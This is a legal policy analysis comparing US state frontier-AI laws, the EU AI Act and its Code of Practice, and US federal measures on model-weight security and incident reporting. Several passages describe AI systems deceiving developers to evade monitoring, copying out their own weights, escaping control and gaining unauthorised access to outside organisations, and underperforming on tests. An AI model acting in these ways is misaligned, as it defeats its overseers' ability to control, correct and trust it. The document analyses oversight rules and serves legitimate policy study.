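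The state acts contain nothing like NIS2's list of ten cybersecurity measures for protecting model weights. A framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards, but no particular standard is compulsory, so the baseline controls are those the developer has written down.

A developer can also rewrite its framework. It must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification, but no official has to approve the change, which can take effect before publication. A developer can therefore drop a commitment it finds too expensive, as long as it explains why.

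Transparency reports create less new work for companies that already publish documentation with their models. Every frontier developer must state a model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. Developers can include all this in a system card, the technical document that leading developers already release with a new model. They may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they describe the kind of material they removed and keep the original for five years.

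The duties on internal use are more novel. "Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party, so a model used only by the company's staff does not need a transparency report. The framework must still cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment it makes of those risks. In California it can replace the default schedule for these summaries with another reasonable one by notifying the state in writing, while in New York the regulator has to agree. The summaries could give officials information about a powerful model months before its release. Their usefulness will depend on the quality of the assessments, for which no act sets a minimum standard.

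### Whistleblowers and auditors

California and Illinois rely partly on employees to tell officials whether a developer is keeping its promises. A developer in either state may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the authorities or a superior about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel, send the person who reported a monthly update, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any accused in a report. In California, once an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

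Covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices a danger by chance may not qualify. Kodama and Chen note that California's general whistleblower law protects all employees in the state who report a violation of a statute, but protection is less clear when a danger violates no statute. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers.

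Illinois adds an audit requirement for large developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether a developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks and transparency. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls and recommend improvements where it finds material deviations. These duties give the audit some substance, but an auditor could still find that a company perfectly followed a weak framework. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* therefore overstates the requirement when it describes "safety audits of frontier AI models".

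The rules on the auditor's independence are fairly strict. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer published, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The first audits are due in 2028, when the duty to publish a framework also begins in Illinois.

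### Four kinds of critical safety incident

All three acts define the critical safety incidents that a developer must report in almost identical words. An event qualifies in any of four cases:

1. Someone gets at a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out without authorization, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model kills or injures someone.
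4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour that an evaluation was designed to provoke does not count.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

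It is surprising that the first kind requires an injury. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would have no duty to report it. If someone were hurt later, the developer would have to connect the injury to the stolen copy, which it can no longer monitor. Thieves who want to study the model or build on it may never injure anyone. These acts therefore require less reporting of theft, the oldest of the three security concerns, than ordinary cybersecurity law does.

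For the model that damages a hospital's computers, the answer depends on details that have little to do with the developer's conduct. If an agent escapes its operator's control and a patient dies because the computers fail, the developer must report a loss of control. If the hospital loses records and money but no patient is hurt, the third kind does not apply, and the second seems to require damage on the scale of $1 billion. (One could read the statutory phrase, "harm resulting from the materialization" of such a risk, more loosely, to include the first small losses, but the thresholds would then do little work.)

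The result changes again if a customer deliberately uses the model to attack the hospital. The definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack the customer supervised would fall outside it. The developer would not obviously have lost control of the model either, so it might have nothing to report even if patients died. By contrast, expert-level help with a biological weapon falls within the definition however closely a person directs the model.

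Only the fourth kind of incident requires no harm, so it is the closest these acts come to a duty to report near misses and the most likely to matter for an event like the Hugging Face breach. The model must still deceive its own developer, so an agent that openly exploits a weak barrier may not qualify. Someone must also judge that the behaviour demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and an employee of the company will be the first to make that judgment.

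### Deadlines, offices and penalties

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Passed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Passed; takes effect 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
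| Where death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Usual recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| First public summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

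California's 15-day reporting deadline is long compared with the 24-hour deadline for warnings in EU cybersecurity law, but the state's office receives reports mainly so that the government can learn from them, and the act does not require it to warn anyone. The state acts have a separate 24-hour rule for imminent danger, which requires the developer to contact whichever police or public safety agency suits the emergency.

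The deadlines also start at different points. California's runs from when the developer "discovers" the incident, which might give companies a reason to investigate slowly. Illinois's starts once the company knows enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if its managers have not yet reached that conclusion. New York's law lists both starting points, joined by "or", so a company could argue that the later one applies.

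Reports are exempt from public records laws in all three states, and officials may pass them to other government bodies, including federal ones. None of the acts contains the limited-use protection found in some cybersecurity laws, so nothing in them stops an Attorney General from using a developer's report as evidence that the developer broke its framework. It is hard to know whether this will discourage reporting, but it gives a company that is unsure whether an event fits the definition another reason to decide that it doesn't.

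Developers may eventually be able to follow a federal reporting rule instead of a state's own. Each act provides for state officials to designate a federal rule that is at least substantially equivalent, and Illinois also requires that rule to include independent audits. A developer that chose to follow the federal rule and then broke it would also violate the state act. Congress could make these arrangements pointless by pre-empting the state laws.

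### California's first year

California's reporting system is running. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs developers and members of the public to a secure portal for incident reports, which also accepts the confidential summaries on internal use. The page belongs to the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, so California has placed AI reporting alongside its cybersecurity work, much as supporters of the first view would want.

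Outsiders have little evidence for judging the first year. The state does not have to publish anything about the incidents until its first annual report, due from January 2027, and that report will contain only anonymized, aggregated information. Johnson (2025), a reporter at CalMatters, pointed out that the public will therefore not learn which models pose a threat. If the state received only one or two reports, officials might struggle to describe them without identifying the company.

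Fines in California will be easier to observe, because only the Attorney General can seek them and must do so in court. The Attorneys General of New York and Illinois must also sue for the main penalties, but New York's new office and Illinois's emergency management agency can impose the daily fine for a missing disclosure statement after a hearing, without suing. Neither New York nor Illinois can enforce its act before January 2027.

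None of the acts lets officials inspect a developer's premises, order it to change a security practice, or stop it from releasing a model because the model is dangerous. Regulators under NIS2 can do the first two. A state Attorney General who learned that a developer was guarding its weights badly could sue if the company had broken its own framework, but would otherwise have few grounds to act.

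### Evidence at low cost

The best argument for these acts is that legislators do not yet know which rules would work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al. 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes a dilemma in which legislatures may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Because the companies have most of the technical expertise, the state lets them design their own precautions and requires them to disclose their reasoning. AEI's John Bailey likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

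Compliance should cost developers little, since the leading ones already published frameworks and system cards before the law required it. California's legislature acknowledged this earlier publication in the act's findings, but added that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough. A binding duty prevents a company from quietly ending publication when competition gets harder, or from publishing a framework and ignoring it. This improves on a voluntary pledge, even though the company can still amend its framework.

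Supporters also point to the template's spread. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois copied most of it. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, in which it includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. This spread is evidence that legislatures find the template acceptable, but not much evidence that it reduces risk, because two of the three acts have not yet taken effect.

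The state laws' "trust but verify" approach is weaker on verification than on trust, especially in California, where officials depend on what developers and whistleblowers choose to tell them. Ziosi and her co-authors accept much of this. They call SB 53 a critical first step and say that California still needs better evaluation of models and enough information on serious incidents. Their judgment carries weight because they know the law well, but some people involved in their report have since moved to organisations with a stake in it. One co-author now works at Anthropic and another at California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI.

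### Thin duties and small fines

Critics can reasonably object that a company may comply with all of this and remain insecure, because the acts require a security policy but do not require it to be good. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue just over $500 million, a tenth of the share that NIS2 allows for companies in its highest category, and the percentage is lower for larger companies. The acts set fines per violation but do not define how to count violations, so a developer that ignored its own access rules for a year might have committed one violation or hundreds. A court's method of counting would affect the total fine far more than the amount set in the statute.

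Another objection is that states are the wrong authorities for the task. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer warned that a patchwork of state rules would hurt the United States in its competition with China, and argued that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation". He was speaking about state AI legislation in general, when more than 1,000 bills were pending. His complaint about a patchwork applies less to these three acts than to most state AI bills because the acts share so much text.

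The objection is stronger for national security. The developer's most dangerous adversary may be a foreign intelligence service that wants its model weights, and New York's reports will go to the department that supervises banks and insurers. State officials can forward a report to the federal government, but they might never receive one if nobody was injured. The acts also exclude the federal government's lawful activities from the definition of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

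New York's office may be able to fill some of these gaps by regulation. The act allows it to consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, such as having developers provide information after an incident and send it their frameworks. It is unclear whether that power covers thefts of weights that injure nobody, because the legislature itself defined the incidents that developers must report.

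## The European Union's AI Act

The American state acts largely let a developer decide how well to guard its models. The EU's AI Act also covers companies because of the models they build, but it requires their security to be adequate and lets the European Commission judge whether it is. The Act has been in force since August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the EU market when the duties began generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Frontier developers gain little from the later deadline, since they replace their best models every few months.

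### Which models carry systemic risk

Much of the Act regulates particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Every company that supplies one must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Heavier duties, including security requirements, apply only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk.

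The Act defines systemic risk as risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and is large enough to affect the EU market, public safety or society as a whole. Officials can't easily measure that, so the Act presumes a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold, and Kodama and Chen describe a successful argument as a waiver. The Commission can also treat a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because it is unusually capable or has a great many business users.

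The Act has no revenue threshold, so a new company with almost no sales has all of these duties, unlike in California.

### Four duties in Article 55

Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to do four things:

1. Evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
2. Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that could come from developing, selling or using the model.
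3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities.
4. Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

If a company publishes an honest description of weak controls on its model weights and follows it exactly, it has probably complied with SB 53, but the Commission could still find it in breach of the cybersecurity duty in Article 55. The duty also covers buildings and machines, so a data centre that lets visitors near the servers could count against a company even if its software is secure.

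A company cannot tell in advance from a word like "adequate" how much security is enough. The Act addresses this with a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A company may sign the Code and follow it to show that it complies with Article 55.

### The Code's security goal

The Code's chapter on safety and security covers four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each signatory must write down a "security goal" that specifies the attackers its measures are meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. It must then adopt measures that meet the goal, and these may become stricter as a model moves through development.

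The Code's security appendix lists expected security measures, including encryption of stored weights, a register of the devices that hold them, and background checks on people who could get access to them. A signatory may substitute measures that achieve the same purpose. The appendix also classifies a model that copies its own weights out of the company as an insider threat, an idea not found in ordinary cybersecurity law such as NIS2. In practice, developers would respond much as they would to a dishonest engineer, by limiting what the insider can reach and watching for unusual copying.

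The compulsory part of the Code's security goal does not mention state attackers. The Code adds "other expected threat actors", and signatories must consider their models' current and future capabilities, so a frontier developer would find it hard to argue that it expects no interest from a foreign intelligence service. But developers first decide for themselves which attackers to expect, and one that left out states could build much cheaper defences until the AI Office objected.

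The Code is more specific about testing. Kodama and Chen explain that evaluators should get at least twenty business days with a model before its release and, where security permits, versions with minimal safeguards. A model's ordinary refusals can otherwise hide what it is able to do. Independent outsiders should evaluate each new frontier model unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. None of the American state acts requires outsiders to test the model itself.

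Signatories also promise not to retaliate against staff who tell the authorities about systemic risks. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblowing directive has made that protection legally binding for employees whose contracts fall under EU law. Most engineers at the American laboratories do not have such contracts, so they must rely on the promise and on California law.

### Reporting by type of harm

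Article 55 requires prompt reports of serious incidents without setting a number of days. The Code supplies the numbers, which depend on the harm that the model caused or helped to cause:

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Someone's death | 10 days |
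| Serious damage to people's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company has longer to report a death than a power failure, perhaps because a failure in a power grid can spread to other operators within hours. The authorities may be able to limit the spread if they know the cause.

The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough for a report. After the first report, the company must send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The first report covers basic facts such as the dates, the victims and the chain of events. The company can later add its root cause analysis and any patterns it has noticed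 in its monitoring, including data on near misses. A near miss alone does not require a report.

Unlike the American state acts, the Code requires developers to report the theft of weights even if nobody is hurt. If a model damages a hospital's computers, as in the earlier example, the developer seems to have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, or two days if the damage to the hospital's operations is serious and irreversible. The developer would have to report whether or not a patient died. This duty also seems to apply if a customer told the model to attack, because the reporting rules include harm to which the model contributed indirectly. The state acts mostly do not cover such deliberate misuse.

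The Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this to the EU's rule on personal data breaches, under which a notification doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but it isn't certain that the principle will hold in practice. The assurance doesn't prevent the Commission from opening an investigation based on a report.

### Signatories and Meta

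Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign and is the best-known frontier developer outside the Code.

A company that does not sign the Code still has every duty in Article 55. It must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission's guidelines suggest a gap analysis comparing its measures with the Code's. The guidelines also warn that it may face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it works. The Code's deadlines do not bind it. If Meta reported a theft of model weights on the eighth day, it would have to explain why that was "without undue delay", and the Commission would probably compare the delay with the Code's five days.

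The Code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding. A signatory that breaks a promise in the Code loses its easiest proof of compliance and would have to show that it met Article 55 in some other way, but it has not automatically broken the law. In California, by contrast, a large developer that breaks its own published framework has violated the statute.

### How the Act reaches companies abroad

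The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The EU's highest court has accepted a similar market-access condition for foreign airlines. A company based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it offers a model there. The representative keeps the technical documents, answers the Commission's questions and must resign if the company breaks the rules. The Commission therefore has a contact in the EU, but the company may have no assets there to seize.

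A company places a model on the market by selling access to it or by building it into a product that the company sells or uses in the EU. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for models used in purely internal processes, but it does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer whose staff in Dublin use an unreleased frontier model for their daily work may therefore have to meet all the Article 55 duties for it. If only the staff in San Francisco use it, the model is probably not on the EU market yet, and the Act separately exempts research and testing before release.

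### The Commission's powers

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers, backed by fines, that the Commission can use in sequence. He counts them among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

| Power | What the Commission may do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | Requests to about 30 companies since August |
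| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model itself or appoint independent experts, with access to the model and its source code | None |
| Measures (Article 93) | Require a developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None |
| Fines (Article 101) | Fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. Before sending a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. The Commission can evaluate the model if the answers are not enough, or if the Act's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts warns of a systemic risk. A company under pressure to reduce a risk can offer commitments. The Commission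 can make these binding and close the case, as it does in competition law.

The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with turnover below €500 million, since 3 percent of a larger turnover exceeds €15 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts the maximum above €9 billion. He also gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for refusing information or access to a model, but this looks like a mistake, because Article 101 sets the same 3 percent for those violations.

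None of the three powers lets officials enter a developer's premises, as regulators can under NIS2. Even with such a power, officials could not enter a data centre in Texas without American consent. The Commission therefore has to rely largely on documents to check the physical security that Article 55 requires.

### From August to December 2026

The Commission first used its powers within a month, and by 26 August it had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, later said in an interview that about ten companies with the most advanced models got questions about safety and about twenty got questions about copyright and training data (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad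 sztuczną inteligencją*). She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies had received requests.

The safety questions covered the security of the models, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor use after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes security as protection against physical, human and AI-related risks. The companies also received guidance on how to carry out an outside evaluation. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), some leading developers got no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

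The requests took on a more specific purpose after the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. In October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating both companies over these incidents. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that, according to Euronews, both had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. She notes that her outlet, The Next Web, had not verified the report.

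In the autumn, the Commission asked follow-up questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to a report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that newer frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October, and the Commission has been building secure test environments so that it can examine models itself, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported.

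On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### National security stays with the member states

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as "the sole responsibility of each Member State", so the AI Act does not affect the states' powers in that field. The Act also exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Lucilla Sioli, who heads the AI Office, acknowledged the military exemption when she described the Commission's new powers to members of the European Parliament, according to Agence Europe.

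The word "exclusively" keeps the exemption fairly narrow. The Act does not apply to an intelligence service's use of a system built only for it. But if the company that built the system also sells the underlying model to the public in the EU, Article 55 still applies to the model.

Each state therefore decides how its agencies use frontier models, whom its armed forces buy from, and how to protect a developer on its territory from spies. If a foreign state stole weights from a laboratory in Paris, the developer would report the theft to the AI Office, but French counter-intelligence would have to look for the thief. France could withhold what it learned, because the EU treaties excuse a state from supplying information if it thinks disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The Commission might then have to judge whether the laboratory's security had been adequate without knowing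 how the thief got in. Smaller states may lack a service able to investigate such a theft.

A state has less freedom to regulate the developers themselves on national security grounds. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled, in cases about telephone and internet data, that a government imposing duties on private companies cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. The AI Act's preamble says that the Act's common rules prevent states from adding their own restrictions on developing or selling AI systems unless the Act allows them. A government that wanted to require licences for frontier models for security reasons would have difficulty defending the requirement in court. Only the Commission supervises general-purpose models, and a national authority with concerns can only ask it to act.

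### One regulator for 27 countries

Supporters value this centralisation. EU privacy law relies on 27 national authorities, and critics say some are understaffed and make inconsistent decisions. Christoph argues that direct enforcement by the Commission avoids this problem. The argument applies particularly well to frontier models, because a country of two million people would struggle to hire enough specialists to evaluate one.

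Virkkunen argues that competition between developers has become so fierce that companies may release products without enough testing, and that voluntary restraint cannot be relied on when a competitor might not show any. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she said that warnings from some in the industry that AI could end humanity might be partly marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. No official could enforce that under the state acts, but the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn.

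There is also some evidence that the duty to report has had an effect. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission could not yet fine anybody. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act did require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, but may not require reports of future incidents. Herbosch sits on the Scientific Panel, so he is unlikely to be hostile to the Act.

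Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, was more critical. "We learned of it from a corporate blog," he said, according to The Next Web. Both accounts can be true, because the Commission does not have to share what companies tell it in confidence.

### Delay, staff and political pressure

Most critics of the Act's enforcement want more of it. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises his remarks and a *New York Times* analysis that calls the Act a cautionary tale. The newspaper found that fears about competitiveness slowed the Act's implementation and that shortages of money and staff hampered enforcement. Uuk works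 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules, but the reports he summarises come from independent newsrooms.

Agence Europe reported, in an article on Virkkunen's answer to a question about the AI Office's capacity, that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The office must also supervise AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

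The Commission was also late in appointing its scientific advisers. According to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (2025), it planned in July 2025 to rely on the Scientific Panel's warnings during the year before its own powers began. It appointed the panel on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so the panel was not in place for ten of those twelve months. During that period the AI Office also had trouble getting access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

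Another complaint is that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Three advocacy groups, joined by researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, made this point in an open letter to EU leaders. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing use and test results. They also asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. The Commission's test environments would partly address this once they exist.

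According to *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026), Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued in September for industry-led safety standards alongside government oversight. Their point that practice changes faster than regulation is fair, and the Code already leaves much of the detail to developers. But under their proposal, the companies would write the standards by which the Commission judged them.

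Political pressure has delayed other parts of the Act. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as those on assessing effects on fundamental rights, to December 2027 or later. It did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models. By late September, von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to tighten regulation further, because of the economic and political risks if other countries did not follow.

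Much of the remaining pressure comes from Washington, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The Commission has continued to fine them so far, ordering Google in July to pay €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. The Commission has not been unusually slow to enforce the AI Act. It opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, against the social network X, in December 2023, four months after the main duties began, and fined X two years later. If the AI Office keeps to the same schedule, OpenAI and Anthropic might not learn until 2028 whether their security in the summer of 2026 was adequate.

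## United States federal action: voluntary review, proposed statutes and an export order

The Commission supervises American developers from a distance, through documents, fines and representatives in the EU, while the United States government can reach their offices, staff, servers and model weights directly. This is the main argument for the third of the five views, that frontier AI security is the responsibility of the national government of the developers' home country. Supporters can add that only a national government has intelligence agencies that know which foreign spies are trying to steal the weights.

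As of early December 2026, almost everything the federal government had asked of developers was voluntary. An executive order in June set up a voluntary review of new models, and developers made promises in the White House Accord in September. Two bills in the House of Representatives would create legal duties, but neither has become law. On 12 June, the Commerce Department issued the only binding order controlling who could use a frontier developer's models. The order lasted 18 days, and the department did not publish it.

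### Early access under the June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026, and it is in force. It gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking models' cybersecurity capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence service, uses this process to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".

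The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A company can ask the government whether a model in development is likely to be covered. If so, it can give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before the planned release to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The release to partners comes after the 30 days and before the public release, so a developer that took part in every step might wait much longer than a month to sell its model widely.

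The benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at finding software flaws would not be covered. The process is classified and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate", so a developer may learn the result without the reasons.

The order requires federal agencies to act by set deadlines but places no duty on developers. It also directs prosecutors to prioritize computer crimes that involve AI. The laws against those crimes already applied to everyone, and the main one generally requires intentional access, so it is a poor fit for a developer whose agent escaped by accident.

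The order's section on frontier models includes a disclaimer that it authorises no mandatory licensing, which reassured the industry. The disclaimer only prevents officials from deriving a licence requirement from that section, and the order leaves alone the powers that agencies have under other laws. Commerce relied on one of those laws when it imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days later, so it did not formally contradict the order.

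*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) advises developers that staying out of the framework carries no penalty but could hurt them when they seek government contracts or early access to federal cybersecurity resources. It also sees continuity with the voluntary testing commitments that the Biden White House obtained in 2023. Newsday reported that Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the order.

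Outsiders could not judge the framework that followed, because the government kept it confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September on behalf of a coalition of advocacy groups, asked the President to release it. There is a good reason to classify the benchmarks, since a developer could train a model to underperform on tests it had seen. That reason doesn't apply to the framework itself, which sets out who gets access to a model, when and on what terms.

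### The White House Accord

The six American firms that signed the White House Accord on 29 September promised independent audits, but no authority can fine a firm that fails to hire an auditor. The headline of Duball's report uses the phrase "morally binding", which suggests that the commitments are not legally binding.

A signatory that advertised its compliance but did not comply could still face legal action, because federal law forbids companies to deceive customers or investors. The penalty would be for the false statement rather than the missing audit, so a company could avoid it by announcing that it no longer took part.

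### The FRONTIER Act

The broader of the two bills is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and dated 22 July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and sort developers into three classes with cumulative duties.

| Class | Who belongs to it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has begun training a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each release; report critical safety incidents |
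| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending in the same period | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

The bill's revenue threshold for large developers is $50 million over three years, a tenth of what the state acts require in a single year. The bill could therefore cover well-funded companies with few sales, which the state acts treat as small. Large developers must also meet a spending test, which can only narrow the class. A company with no revenue would still be exempt from the bill's heavier duties.

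Large developers would have to register and pay a fee, much as in New York and Illinois, and the Under Secretary would publish a list of the companies that had filed. A privately held company would also have to name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or has done so in the previous five years. This could matter if a foreign government had bought a stake through an intermediary. The fine for not registering would be $10,000 a day, ten times the amount in the state acts.

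The bill would subject the biggest companies to two outside checks. Auditors would determine each year, as in Illinois, whether a company had followed its own framework. A licensed body would assess whether the framework was good enough and would have to report to the government at least every six months. Critics fault the state acts for letting companies comply with vague frameworks, but under the bill a vague framework could pass the audit and still fail the assessment. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks by regulation, so the bill could eventually lead to compulsory baseline controls for model weights.

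A company meets the bill's "good enough" standard when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, weighted by probability. A very profitable or medically useful model could therefore carry more risk than a less beneficial one, and there is no accepted method for comparing the benefits with the risk. The assessors can't force a company to act. The company must answer their recommendations within 14 days, and the bill sets fines for failing to answer but not for rejecting the recommendations, although Commerce could make some corrections mandatory by regulation.

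The bill's definition of a critical safety incident starts from the text of the state acts but drops most of the references to injury. It covers accessing, altering or copying out a frontier model's weights without authorization, and any loss of control of a model, whether or not anyone is hurt. In the example of the model that damages a hospital's computers, the developer would have to report an escaped agent even if no patient was harmed. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer could argue that an agent that misunderstood its task was never out of control.

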